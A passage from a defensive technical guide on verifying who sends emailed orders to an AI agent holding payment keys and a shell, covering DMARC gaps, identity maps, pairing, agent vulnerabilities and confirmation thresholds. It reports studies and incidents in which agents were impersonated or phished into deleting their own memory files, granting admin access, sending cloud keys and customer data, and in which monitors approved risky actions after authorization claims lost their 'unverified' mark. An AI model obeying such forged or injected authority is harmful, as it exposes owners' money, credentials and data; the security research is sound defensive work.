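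Mailing lists do more damage because many of them add a footer or a subject-line tag, which breaks the DKIM signature as well. List software has got around this by changing the From header to an address at the list's own domain. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain, not the sender's, so an agent that expects dana@example.com will refuse it.

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to fix this. Each forwarder records and signs the message's authentication results on arrival, so the final receiver can see that the message passed before the list changed it. But the receiver has to trust the forwarder, because a dishonest one can sign false results. Chuang and Gondwana point out that ARC is also vulnerable to replay because it uses the same kind of signature as DKIM.

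The IETF is now winding ARC down. ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact", according to a working group charter listed in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) recommends that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on it. The lessons are going into DKIM2, which would have mailing lists record their changes in enough detail for receivers to undo them and check the original signature. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026) says the existing standards fall short most often on mail that passes through forwarders and mailing lists.

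An agent can mostly avoid the issue if Dana writes to its mailbox directly and its software refuses orders that arrive through a mailing list. The software shouldn't accept an "arc=pass" in the results header in place of a DMARC pass.

### Lookalike domains and display names

An attacker can register a domain that differs from example.com by one letter and pass every check for that domain. He can also use any other domain and set the display name, the part of the From header before the address, to "Dana". Herr and Levine explicitly leave both tricks outside DMARC's scope.

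Criminals use them for the kind of order in Dana's example. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign that used fraudulent domains and messages with a CEO's signature. Below the signature was a fabricated "forwarded" invoice in the name of the software company ServiceNow, with branding, line items and the attackers' bank details. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into ServiceNow. The security company Darktrace reports that an attacker got into a mailbox at an academic institution and found a real invoice thread with Siemens. The attacker copied the invoice, changed the bank details and created the domain siemesm.com to send it from.

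The agent's software should compare the sender's full address with a list of known addresses and ignore the display name, because a string comparison catches a swapped letter that a person could easily miss. Domain names can also contain letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones. The DMARC standard has receivers convert such names to plain ASCII before looking them up, and the agent's software should do the same before comparing them. The software shouldn't leave the comparison to the language model, which might accept "Dana" at a plausible address for the same reasons a busy person would.

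This protects the agent against someone impersonating Dana. It is less effective if a fake supplier deceives Dana and she forwards the invoice, because the instruction then really does come from her address.

### Shared services and Direct Send

Some strangers can send mail through servers that example.com has approved. Dana's SPF record includes the servers of mailhost.example, which may have thousands of other customers. If one of those customers can put dana@example.com in both the envelope and the From header, the message passes SPF with alignment, and so passes DMARC.

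The hosting company is supposed to prevent this, but such checks often have gaps. Chen and colleagues tested whether someone with an ordinary account at a mail provider could send a signed message that showed another user's address. It worked, by one method or another, at seven of the eight providers they tried, with Outlook.com the exception. Herr and Levine warn about permissive senders too, and report that the DMARC working group had a lively discussion about dropping SPF from DMARC altogether but reached no consensus. They suggest putting a question mark in front of the risky entry instead:

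```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 ?include:mailhost.example -all
```

Mail from the hosting company's servers now gets "neutral" rather than "pass", so it needs an aligned DKIM signature to pass DMARC. This helps only if the company doesn't also sign other customers' mail with example.com's key. Dana could also send orders to the agent from a separate subdomain that no outside service may use.

Microsoft 365 has a related weakness in a feature called Direct Send, which lets devices such as office printers email a company's own staff without logging in. MITRE reports that attackers abuse it to pose as internal users. If the agent's mailbox is in the same Microsoft 365 organization as Dana's, a stranger may be able to deliver a message that looks like internal mail. The message should still fail DMARC, because the machine that sent it isn't in the SPF record and the message has no signature from the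 company. But it could get through if somebody has exempted internal mail from the DMARC rule. The agent's software should require a DMARC pass for all mail, including mail from colleagues, and a company that doesn't need Direct Send can turn it off.

### A hijacked mailbox

An attacker who gets into Dana's real mailbox doesn't need any of these tricks, because his messages pass every check just as hers do.

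Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a simulated attack of this kind. Barracuda's testers started with one employee's compromised account and used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to work out who ran the company and to draft a message to the CEO in the employee's style. The CEO clicked the link in the message, which led through a server that captured his login session, so the testers got into his account despite its multifactor authentication. They then asked Copilot to summarize recent financial emails and found a transfer of 247,500 USD awaiting final approval.

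The testers then wrote to the finance team from the CEO's mailbox and asked them to change the recipient's bank details. The message passed every authentication check, and the finance team sent the money to the new account. A forwarding rule diverted the team's replies to the testers, so the CEO never saw them and the testers could answer any questions.

Barracuda sells email security, and its write-up ends with a pitch for its products. The write-up describes a single attack in a controlled test, so it shows that the steps can work in sequence but not how often they would succeed against a real finance team. However, the messages in any real hijacking would also pass authentication.

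Barracuda concludes that the AI assistant made the attackers faster but gave them no new privileges. That's true of an assistant that reads a mailbox its user could read anyway. Dana's agent would give an attacker new privileges, because it holds a payment credential and a shell. Barracuda's testers still had to persuade a finance team, but an attacker with access to Dana's mailbox would only have to email an agent that already accepts instructions from her address. The attacker could look up her earlier instructions and copy their wording. If the agent replied to ask for confirmation, the attacker could answer yes and delete the exchange.

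In *Your email knows where your money is*, Chadha recommends that people call the sender on a number they already have, not one in the email. An agent likewise needs confirmation through a channel outside the mailbox.

The table lists each failure with the measures that deal with it.

| Failure | Does DMARC catch it? | What does |
|---|---|---|
| Programs disagree about the sender | Not reliably | Refusing any message without exactly one plain From address that matches the server's result |
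| Replay of a signed message | No | Checking the signed recipient and date, and remembering past orders |
| Additions to a signed message | No | Signing all important headers twice and the whole body |
| Results header written by the sender | Yes, but the software may read the wrong header | Accepting only the header from the agent's own server, which deletes copies of its name |
| Forwarding or a mailing list | It may fail genuine mail | Writing to the agent directly, with a DKIM signature |
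| Lookalike domain or display name | No | Comparing the full address with a list, in code |
| Another customer of a shared service | No | A question mark in the SPF record, or a separate subdomain for orders |
| Direct Send | Usually | Requiring a pass for internal mail too, or turning the feature off |
| Hijacked mailbox | No | Confirmation by a route outside the mailbox |

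## From a verified address to a person with limited powers

A DMARC pass connects a message to a domain, but Dana's agent also needs a way to determine which person uses the address and what that person may tell it to do. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a language model is unreliable at judging messages from a description of the owner in its instructions, and that ordinary code should instead make the decision from a table the model can't edit.

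### When the model judges identity

Shapira and colleagues left the judgment to the models. Their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, so the results provide little evidence about a carefully configured agent.

One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris. A participant whose requests Ash had already refused changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused again. The participant then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier refusals and relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. It accepted an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and gave the participant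 administrative access.

The researchers suggest adding the owner's user ID to the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but it would still rely on the model to compare the IDs, whereas code can compare them on every message in every channel. Several participants failed to pass for the owner before one succeeded this way, so a few correct refusals don't prove much about a model's judgment.

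A user ID, like an email address, identifies an account rather than the person using it. The two agents that asked a possibly stolen Discord account to vouch for itself had also based their trust on a user ID. The ID was correct, but it stays the same when a thief takes over the account. The owner therefore has to decide in advance how much the account may do if somebody steals it.

### A phishing test with written rules

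*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), from the data-security company Varonis, describes a test closer to Dana's situation. The testers connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox full of invented business data and sent it four kinds of phishing email. They used two models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) and two sets of instructions. The strict set told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests.

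In the first test, "Dan", supposedly the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail address and asked for access to a test system during an emergency. The agent searched the mailbox and sent him cloud keys, database connection strings and server logins. In the second, someone claiming to be a colleague working from home asked for the week's customer export, and the agent sent out data on 247 companies. Both attacks worked under both sets of instructions. After the first attack, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning trace that it had broken the policy.

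The agent was much better at resisting technical deception. When a malicious app asked for access to a Google account, the agent inspected the app and stopped before granting consent. It also refused a fake gift card offer under the strict instructions, but under the looser ones it opened the page and typed in invented credentials before it recognized the fraud.

Varonis found that additional written rules about email reduced the number of successful attacks but didn't prevent all of them in the credential tests. The company sells security products, and it reports one outcome for each scenario instead of a success rate over many attempts. "Dan" hadn't forged anything, so a program that compared his Gmail address with the team lead's real one would have stopped the message.

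### What models attempt and what a check allows

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested both models and an external check. The agents had a tool that deletes files, and the attacker planted a record in their memory that contained a false claim of authority to order a deletion. The attack came through memory rather than email, but both kinds of attack test whether a model will accept a claim of authority in its input.

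The main experiment had 14,294 trials with 50 differently worded prompts on 29 model endpoints. The rate of dangerous tool calls depends heavily on how one counts them:

- Calls that named the protected directory averaged 1.21% across the endpoints. This was the only counting rule that Leong had fixed before collecting the data.
- If calls to delete a parent folder also count, the average is 12.9%.
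- Any delete call at all occurred in 20.2% of trials.

The first version of the paper reported only the lowest figure. None of the three figures is a general rate for AI agents, because the results varied widely with the model and the wording. With one fixed attack, three models made the delete call in all 150 trials. Anthropic's models never made that call in more than 2,400 trials that included explicit claims of authority.

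Asking a model to think about the record first had equally uneven effects. With one version of that instruction, GPT-4.1-mini questioned the record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. With a longer version, which ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it never questioned the record and deleted files in all 150 trials. An owner who relies on such an instruction would have to retest it after every change of model or wording.

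Leong then put a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program accepted only records with a valid signature and limited each one to certain files. In 1,350 sandbox trials, it rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before they reached a model. The agents tried 83 times to delete a file outside the permitted area, but no such file was deleted. The checks follow fixed rules, so these results show only that the program worked as designed. A skilled attacker might still get around it. A separate set of 473 attacks exposed one flaw, which Leong patched. Leong has not published code or data for others to check.

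The program couldn't determine whether a properly authorized request was a good idea. When someone asked for deletions that their permission allowed, the agent carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. An attacker with access to Dana's mailbox could make similar requests, which is a reason to limit the permissions attached to her address.

### A check that read only the From header

Code can also get this wrong. ZeptoClaw, another open-source agent program that can receive email, had a list of approved senders. GitLab's *GHSA-4cm8-xpfv-jv6f* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that the program checked only the address in the From header against this list.

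Suppose a stranger forges Dana's address, which is on the list. If the mail server records "dmarc=fail" but still delivers the message, ZeptoClaw matches the address to its list and treats the text as trusted input without checking that the address is genuine.

GitLab rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium severity) and advises users to upgrade to version 0.7.6. The database entry doesn't describe the code change. The general remedy is to require a passing result for the domain in the From header before checking the list. A program shouldn't leave this to the mail server's spam filter, because the person who configures that filter may not know that an agent acts on instructions sent to the mailbox.

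### The identity map

An identity map is a table, kept outside the model, that ties each verified address or account to a person and to what that person may order. Dana's might start like this:

| Address | Expected signing domain | Person | Role | May order by email alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dana@example.com | example.com | Dana | Owner | Summaries, calendar changes, draft payments, replies to known contacts |
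| bob@example.com | example.com | Bob | Colleague | Meeting requests |
| accounts@example.com | example.com | The bookkeeper | Bookkeeper | Copies of invoices, payment status |
| billing@supplier.example | supplier.example | The supplier's billing office | Supplier | Nothing, but the agent may file its invoices for Dana |

The last column shows what each person is authorized to do, which a plain list of trusted senders leaves out. If the agent treats every listed sender alike, the bookkeeper can tell it to do anything Dana can. Even Dana's authority is limited, in case someone breaks into her mailbox.

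The map lists whole addresses because a rule covering everyone at example.com would give Bob and the bookkeeper the same powers as Dana. An address that isn't in the map has no powers.

The agent must not be able to edit the map. An attacker who persuades the model to add a row gains permanent access, much as Ash's attacker did by having Ash rewrite its own files. If the agent has a shell, telling it not to edit the map isn't enough. The map should belong to a different user account or sit on another machine, and the agent's software should have read-only access to it.

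The software has to apply the limits when it receives a tool call. If it only adds "this sender may arrange meetings" to the prompt, enforcement depends on the model. Varonis similarly recommends limiting the data an agent can query based on who triggered the task, so that an outsider's message can't start a search of all the company's files.

### The order of the checks

The software should go through these steps before the model receives any part of the message:

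1. **Read the receiving server's result.** It finds the Authentication-Results header that mx.inbox.example added and ignores any others.
2. **Require an aligned pass.** The header must contain "dmarc=pass", and its "header.from" domain must match the domain of the message's single From address.
3. **Look up the sender.** The software searches the map for the whole address and ignores the display name.
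4. **Compare the signing domain.** At least one DKIM signature that passed must come from the domain in the sender's row.
5. **Attach the role.** The software creates a record of the person, the channel and the permitted actions, and links it to the message. It stores the record outside the text that the model reads.
6. **Otherwise, quarantine the message.** If any step fails, the software puts the message in a folder the agent can't open.

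The fourth step blocks messages that pass DMARC but come from other customers of Dana's mail host or from the newsletter service at news.example.com, unless the host or the newsletter service also has a key for example.com itself.

Some suppliers have no DMARC record, so their mail can never pass the second step. Dana could make an exception for a supplier whose mail always has a DKIM signature from the same domain as its From address. She should do this only for senders with very limited permissions.

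No part of a quarantined message should reach the model, including the subject line and attachment names, because the text can influence what the model does even with a warning label attached. If the software notifies Dana, it should send her a fixed sentence over another channel, with the sender's address and the step that failed.

A new customer's first email also ends up in quarantine. A company that wants its agent to deal with the public could send such messages to a separate agent with no access to payments, files or the shell. The checks for replayed messages and malformed headers should also come before the fifth step, so that an old order can't be assigned a new role.

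### Three implementations

*Email Sender Authentication* documents a working version of this check for Lobster, a personal agent with an iCloud mailbox. About once a minute, the software looks for new mail and runs a script on each message before the agent sees it. The script takes the address from the From header and looks it up in a file of trusted senders. Each entry in the file has a name, one or more addresses and the domains that should have signed the person's mail. The script then reads the results that iCloud's servers recorded and compares the signing domain with the entry. It gives one of four verdicts:

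- **verified:** DKIM and SPF passed, and the signing domain matches. The agent handles the message normally.
- **suspicious:** a check failed or the signing domain is wrong. The agent must not act on the message, and the owner gets an alert.
- **unknown:** there is no trustworthy authentication result. The software quarantines the message.
- **untrusted:** the sender isn't in the file. The software quarantines the message.

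The script compares the signing domain with the one expected for the sender instead of looking for a DMARC result. This gives similar protection, because a forger who signs with his own domain doesn't match Dana's entry. If mail has two signatures, one from the sender's own domain and one from the mail provider, the script accepts a match with either. But it also accepts subdomains, so mail from the newsletter service at news.example.com could get through if it also passed SPF.

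Lobster's trusted-senders file has no column for permissions. The sample file lists an owner and a partner, and verified mail from either proceeds. That may be fine in a household, but Dana's company would need to add roles.

The documentation also explains how to test the check by sending a forged message from a server that permits it and confirming that the verdict is "suspicious". This test is worth copying because a broken check may go unnoticed as long as only honest people write to the agent.

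Mnexa-AI's *e2a* is an email gateway for agents. It receives the mail, checks SPF and DKIM, and passes each message on with a signed statement of the results. Its definition of "verified" is weak because it requires only that SPF or DKIM passed. The forgery from invoice-post.example passed both, for the attacker's own domain. The documentation doesn't mention comparing that domain with the From header, so a developer who relies on the "verified" field should make the comparison or find out whether the gateway does.

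The gateway is better at protecting a result after it has produced one. It deletes any copies of its own status headers that a sender has added. Its signature covers the sender, the result, the message ID and a hash of the message, so nobody can move a good result to a different message. It also signs each delivery to the agent's software, which should reject a delivery more than five minutes old. The owner can have incoming messages held for review and choose whether they are rejected or released if nobody responds in time. For a quarantine, the choice should be rejection, because release would send an unreviewed message to the agent.

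The OpenClaw plugin *openclaw-channel-imap*, an early release by antarien, connects an agent to an ordinary mailbox. By default it drops mail that lacks an Authentication-Results header or fails SPF, DKIM or DMARC. It identifies the sender by the envelope address rather than the From header, on the grounds that the envelope is harder to forge.

This choice leaves a gap, because DMARC authenticates the From header. An attacker could put his own address there, sign the message with his own key and get a genuine DMARC pass, while giving dana@example.com as the envelope sender. With Dana's strict SPF record, the SPF result is "fail" and the plugin drops the message. But if her record ended in "~all", the result would be "softfail". The documentation covers only failures, so such a message might get through and count as Dana's. Software should require a pass for the same address it looks up.

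The plugin accepts mail from anyone until the owner sets up a list of senders. To compensate, it wraps every message in a warning not to follow instructions in it or use tools that change outside systems. The warning also applies to the owner's mail, so the plugin is better suited to an agent that answers public inquiries than to one that follows emailed instructions. As antarien acknowledges, the warning may not work, and the plugin can't restrict the tools that the agent has elsewhere in OpenClaw.

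| | Lobster | e2a | IMAP plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result required | SPF and DKIM pass, expected signing domain | SPF or DKIM pass counts as "verified" | A results header without failures |
| Address used as the identity | From header | "Verified sender", not defined further | Envelope sender |
| Mail from unlisted senders | Quarantined | Delivered with its status, or held for review | Accepted until the owner sets a list |
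| Different permissions for each person | No | No | No |

### Pairing

Pairing is the one-time procedure that adds a new address or account to the map. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes the process for direct messages in chat. When an unknown person writes to the agent, the software replies with an eight-character code instead of processing the message. An administrator can then approve the request in the control panel or by typing the code on the command line. The code expires after an hour. Each account the agent uses on a chat service can have at most three pending requests, and the software ignores further ones until a place becomes free.

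The software sends a code to anyone who asks, so an attacker only needs Dana to approve the wrong request. If a message from "Bob" arrives, she should ask Bob in person or by phone to read out his code, and compare it with the one in the list. Otherwise she is relying on the display name, as Ash did.

The limit of three stops a stranger from burying the genuine request under hundreds of others, but it also lets the stranger block newcomers by filling all three places. GitLab's *GHSA-wwfp-w96m-c6x8* (2026) describes a flaw that made this worse. Before version 2026.3.31, all of the agent's accounts on one chat service shared the limit, so requests to one account could block pairing on another.

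Approving a sender in the control panel gives them access only to direct messages, unless the administrator also ticks a box that makes them a command owner. Command owners can change the configuration and approve shell commands. On the command line, the first sender approved automatically becomes a command owner if there isn't one yet. If Dana tries out the feature there by approving Bob before the agent has a command owner, she also gives him the power to change its configuration and approve its shell commands.

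OpenClaw's list of services with built-in pairing includes many chat services and SMS but not email. Copying the procedure to email unchanged would be a mistake, because the software would send a code to whatever address a forger had typed. It is safer for Dana to start the process from a session she has already authenticated. She enters the new address and a role, and the software emails a code to that address. The person sends the code back, and the software accepts the reply only if it passes DMARC. This proves that the person controls the mailbox, but Dana still has to make sure that she typed the right address. For a supplier, she should take the address from a contract or a phone call, not from a recent email.

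### Approval for one setting that counted in another

An approval should apply only where the owner gave it. In OpenClaw, the owner can keep a separate list of people whose messages trigger the agent in a group chat. GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026) reports that people the owner had approved for direct messages could also pass the group check. *GHSA-gp3q-wpq4-5c5h*, in the OSV vulnerability database, explains that this happened on the chat service LINE because OpenClaw built the group list partly from stored direct-message approvals. Version 2026.2.26 separated the group list from those approvals.

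OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026) describes the same flaw in Signal groups and rates it 3.7 out of 10. The low score seems reasonable for a typical user, since the attacker must already have an approved account. The flaw could matter more in Dana's company. Suppose she lets Bob ask the agent about his vacation days by direct message, and Bob also belongs to a group chat where the agent takes deployment orders from two engineers. With the flaw, the agent would accept orders from Bob there too. The map therefore needs to record the person, the channel and the setting (direct message or group) for each permission.

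### Several accounts for one person

Dana may write to the agent by email, on Telegram and on Discord. Each account needs an identifier that can't pass to somebody else. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw in which the Telegram check could match a username instead of the permanent numeric ID. If a person gives up a username, a stranger can claim it. The Google Chat check could match an email address instead of the permanent account name.

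OpenClaw has a setting that links one person's accounts, so that their direct messages from different services count as coming from the same person. Its access groups let the owner define a set of trusted people once and use it on several services. Linking also lets Dana's block on a person apply to all of that person's known accounts. Ash's suspicions, by contrast, did not carry over when the attacker opened a new channel.

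Linked accounts shouldn't automatically share their permissions. If each of Dana's accounts has all her permissions, an attacker can target the one with the weakest protection. The map can record that all three accounts belong to Dana and still allow different actions from each.

### Removing people

When Bob leaves the company, his row should be deleted even if his mailbox is closed, because a successor might get the same address. If a supplier goes out of business and its domain registration later lapses, a stranger can register the domain, publish new keys and pass every check in the list. Dana should therefore review rows that nobody has used for a while.

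The one-hour limit in OpenClaw's pairing applies to the request, so Dana can't count on an approval to expire. A person can also be listed among the approved senders, in the configured allowlist, in an access group and as a command owner, so removing one entry may leave the others in force. Dismissing a pending request doesn't block the sender, who can ask again.

When an e2a user replaces the secret used to sign deliveries to the agent, the old one keeps working for another 24 hours. This is convenient for planned maintenance, but after a theft Dana would want her own software to reject the old secret immediately.

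### Text that somebody else wrote

A verified message can contain text from people who have no role in the map, for example when Dana replies below a long thread, forwards an invoice or attaches a contract. The DKIM signature covers that text too, but doesn't show who wrote it.

OpenClaw has separate settings for who may trigger the agent and for what additional text the model receives, such as quoted messages and thread history. By default, the model receives all of it. The owner can restrict it to text from approved senders, with an option to keep one quoted reply. This works best on chat services, where the software can look up the author of a quoted message. In an email, quoted text is part of the body, and anyone can type the ">" signs and "forwarded message" lines around it.

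Software can't reliably separate Dana's words from other people's text in an email, but it can mark the email as containing outside text if it finds an attachment or signs of quoting. The agent may then summarize the invoice and prepare a payment for Dana to review, but it must get her approval before taking any action that changes something. The software will miss some quoted text. Dana can reduce this problem by sending her instructions in short new messages and forwarding documents separately.

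Varonis distinguishes prompt injection from its "Dan" emails, which were plausible requests from the wrong person. The role attached to a message limits the damage in both cases, as long as the software doesn't apply Dana's role to everything she forwards.

### Keeping the status through hand-offs

Many agent systems pass work from one agent to another. One agent reads the email, another summarizes it, a third carries out the task, and a fourth model may check the proposed action. That model might receive only "payment authorized by Dana", with no indication that the claim came from an unverified email.

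*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a claim of authorization is marked as unverified. A model acting as safety monitor had to approve or refuse 40 actions that would be acceptable with proper authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. The model's notes included a claim that the action was authorized, either marked as unverified or with no mark. Without the mark, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Some other models approved nearly everything even with the mark.

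The mark often disappeared even without an attacker. When models condensed the notes for storage in memory, 36% to 90% of the results, depending on the model, presented the authorization as a plain fact. Ordinary summaries did so 10% to 13% of the time. In a complete chain of summarizer, memory and monitor, approval of the risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

Most of the models in this study are small, and Hu wrote the 40 actions for it, so these percentages may not carry over to the strongest current models. A better summarizer kept the wording in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions after the memory step. Instructions to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but had no effect on others or led them to refuse legitimate requests too. One monitor refused every harmless request when the original mark was present.

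Hu therefore recommends carrying the status as structured data attached to the claim. For Dana's message, the record from the fifth step might look like this:

```
{ "message": "m-4821", "body_hash": "<hash>",
  "person": "dana", "channel": "email", "dmarc": "pass",
  "role": "owner-by-email", "outside_text": true }
```

Each agent in the chain passes on the message number, and the software that executes tool calls uses it to look up the record. What the agents write in their summaries therefore doesn't change which actions the message may trigger. An agent that hands over a task may reduce the permissions but not add to them. If a task draws on several messages, the software should allow only actions that every sender may order. When the record is sent between services on different machines, it also needs a signature like the one e2a uses, so that the recipient can detect changes.

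OpenClaw has had a bug of this kind. According to GitLab, it stored messages sent from one agent session to another as if the user had written them, with no record of where they came from. The receiving model could then treat another agent's text as a direct order from the owner.

### Dana's message in the map

The message from dana@example.com asked for a payment of 4,800 USD to a new account and a run of the deployment script. The software can now deal with each of the four possible explanations:

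| What happened | Result of the checks | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dana wrote it | Pass, role "owner by email" | Draft the payment, but not send it or run the script |
| A stranger forged her address | No aligned pass | Nothing, because the message is in quarantine |
| Someone broke into her mailbox | Pass, role "owner by email" | The same as if Dana had written it |
| She forwarded a supplier's email with the script line in it | Pass, usually with the outside-text mark | Summarize the email and draft the payment |

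Neither request is on the list of things that Dana's address can order by email alone, so the agent sends no money and runs no script in any of the four cases. The thief in her mailbox can still get summaries, change her calendar and send replies to known contacts. Dana may want to shorten the list, especially if the agent can summarize files that were never in her mailbox. Dana herself can no longer pay a new supplier by email, unless the software can confirm the request with her in a way that keeps the thief from answering for her.

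## Which actions need a second factor

Step-up authentication works only if the software can tell which of Dana's orders are risky enough to need a second factor. It needs rules for when to ask, because people tend to approve frequent prompts without much thought. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts.

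### Five criteria

Published designs have a common core. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent turns to a human if the action is irreversible, if it costs more than a spending limit, or if the estimated chance of success is too low. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. An agent that takes orders by email needs a few more criteria:

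1. **Reversibility.** Dana can restore a file from the trash, but not one that the agent has permanently deleted. A bank transfer is somewhere in between, because the bank may be able to recall it if she notices quickly.
2. **Size of the loss.** This includes the work of repairing the damage as well as any money that is gone.
3. **Reach.** Dana can correct a wrong entry in her own calendar. Once an email or a payment has left the company, she depends on other people to undo it.
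4. **Novelty of the recipient.** A fraudster needs the money or data to go somewhere he controls, which is usually an account or address that the agent has never used.
5. **Route.** An order that Dana gives in a freshly authenticated session is less likely to be false than one that arrives by email. An email with forwarded text in it deserves less trust than a short new one.

Some automatic checks depend heavily on how an instruction reaches the agent. *Ajar* (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews tool calls and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. Auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for it was in the user's own input. That may be fine when a programmer is typing the input, but if an email agent's software passes incoming mail to the model as user input, a similar check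 might treat every sender as the owner.

One option is to have the model apply the criteria itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios, including pairs designed to differ in a single feature. Depending on the model, making an action irreversible reduced how often it went ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, and raising the stakes reduced this by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. These figures are rough because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

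More worryingly, every model stopped to ask less often when doing the task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models were also tested with an explicit written policy, and they followed it with 97.3% to 100% accuracy. That is a good reason to write the rules down. Once they are that explicit, ordinary code can apply them, as it does with the identity map.

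### When asking is worth the trouble

The first three criteria affect the loss from a false order, and the last two affect the chance that an order is false. To combine them, let *p* be the chance that an order is false, *L* the loss if the agent carries out a false order, *d* the share of false orders that confirmation catches, and *c* the cost of asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, Dana pays c every time, and the false orders that slip through still cost p × L × (1 − d) on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

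```
c + p × L × (1 − d)  <  p × L
```

which simplifies to

```
p × L × d  >  c
```

Suppose that one order in 2,000 is false and that confirmation catches 80% of those. Answering a prompt takes Dana 20 seconds, which costs 0.33 USD if her time is worth 60 USD an hour. Asking her breaks even when a false order would lose 0.33 / (1/2,000 × 0.8), or about 830 USD. For the 4,800 USD invoice, asking costs 0.33 USD and prevents an expected loss of 1.92 USD, so the agent should ask.

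All of these inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Assumption | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| As above | 825 USD |
| New payee, so 1 order in 100 is false | 41 USD |
| Familiar payee, so 1 order in 20,000 is false | 8,250 USD |
| Confirmation catches only 20% of false orders | 3,300 USD |
| Confirmation catches none, because the thief answers it himself | None: asking never pays |

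The invoice is for a new payee, so the second row is closer to Dana's situation than the first. In the last row, the formula comes out against asking, but the payment may still be unsafe, so either Dana needs a better way to confirm it or the agent should refuse.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a robot that can either act on its own diagnosis of a fault or ask a human first. In its example, if the robot is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% accuracy, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. If the penalty for asking becomes six times as large, the accuracy below which the robot should ask drops from 82% to 24%. This gives Dana a reason to make confirmation quick, because a lower c justifies asking about smaller sums.

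The least reliable input is p, the share of orders that are false. If one order in 2,000 is false, a company that gives its agent 500 orders a year would see a false one every four years on average, so Dana can't measure p from her own records. An attacker can also change p by keeping false orders just below her threshold.

The rule fails when nobody can put an upper bound on L, as with a leaked server password or a script that might erase the customer database. Dana could enter a guess, but the result would only look precise. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored information, adds a second test. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is below a limit *and* the chance of a loss above that limit is very small. This catches actions that are nearly always harmless but occasionally ruinous. It still requires an estimate of how often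 the ruinous loss happens, which Dana doesn't have for the server password either. The software should always ask before taking such actions, or refuse them.

### Limits on the running total

If the agent pays anything under 830 USD without confirmation, a thief with access to Dana's email can order sixteen payments of 300 USD and collect the full 4,800 USD. The software also has to limit the total paid since the last confirmation.

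EU payment law has such a limit. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment providers to use strong customer authentication, which checks at least two independent factors, but lists exemptions. A provider may skip the check for an online payment of up to 30 EUR if the payer's previous online payments since the last check total no more than 100 EUR or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are 50 EUR for the current payment and either 150 EUR in total or five payments for previous ones since the last check.

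These rules still apply but are due to be replaced. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament's final vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026, and most of the new regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. The detailed figures could also change, since PwC Legal (2026) expects most of the new technical standards within 12 to 18 months of entry into force. The regulation binds banks and other payment providers, so Dana would be adopting the idea voluntarily.

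She might allow payments of up to 300 USD each to suppliers she has paid before, and up to 800 USD in total between confirmations. A few details matter here:

- **The pending payment.** The EU text counts only *previous* payments. Read literally, someone who has already spent 100 EUR can spend another 30 without a check. Dana's software should include the payment it is about to make.
- **Parallel runs.** Some agent software starts a separate run for each email. If ten runs read the running total at the same moment, each one may conclude that there is room for its payment. The software should reserve the amount before it pays.
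- **Resetting the total.** Under the EU rule, any strong authentication resets the count. A thief could use up the allowance, wait for Dana to confirm a genuine payment, and start again. When she confirms something, the software should also show her the payments that went through without confirmation.

The EU regulation also lets a provider skip the check for payees on the customer's trusted list, but not when the customer creates or changes the list. Dana's software should likewise treat a changed account number as a new payee, even if the supplier's name is the same. Otherwise, someone who alters the number on file could receive a payment without a check because Dana has paid that supplier before.

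The software can also keep running totals of things other than money, such as deleted files, new recipients or exported customer records. It should count records rather than emails, because a single request in Varonis's phishing test yielded data on 247 companies.

### Using a secret and revealing it

Dana's agent needs a key for the payment service to pay anyone, but the key doesn't have to be in the language model's input. The model can issue a tool call with a payee and an amount, and a separate program can add the key and send the request. That way, an email can't cause the model to reveal the key.

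With this arrangement, using a secret is about as risky as the action it makes possible. If the agent may pay a known supplier 200 USD without asking, it may use the payment key to do so. Revealing the key is much more dangerous because Dana can't put a useful bound on the loss. A thief with a copy can make payments from his own computer, where her limits and confirmations don't apply, until somebody notices and replaces the key.

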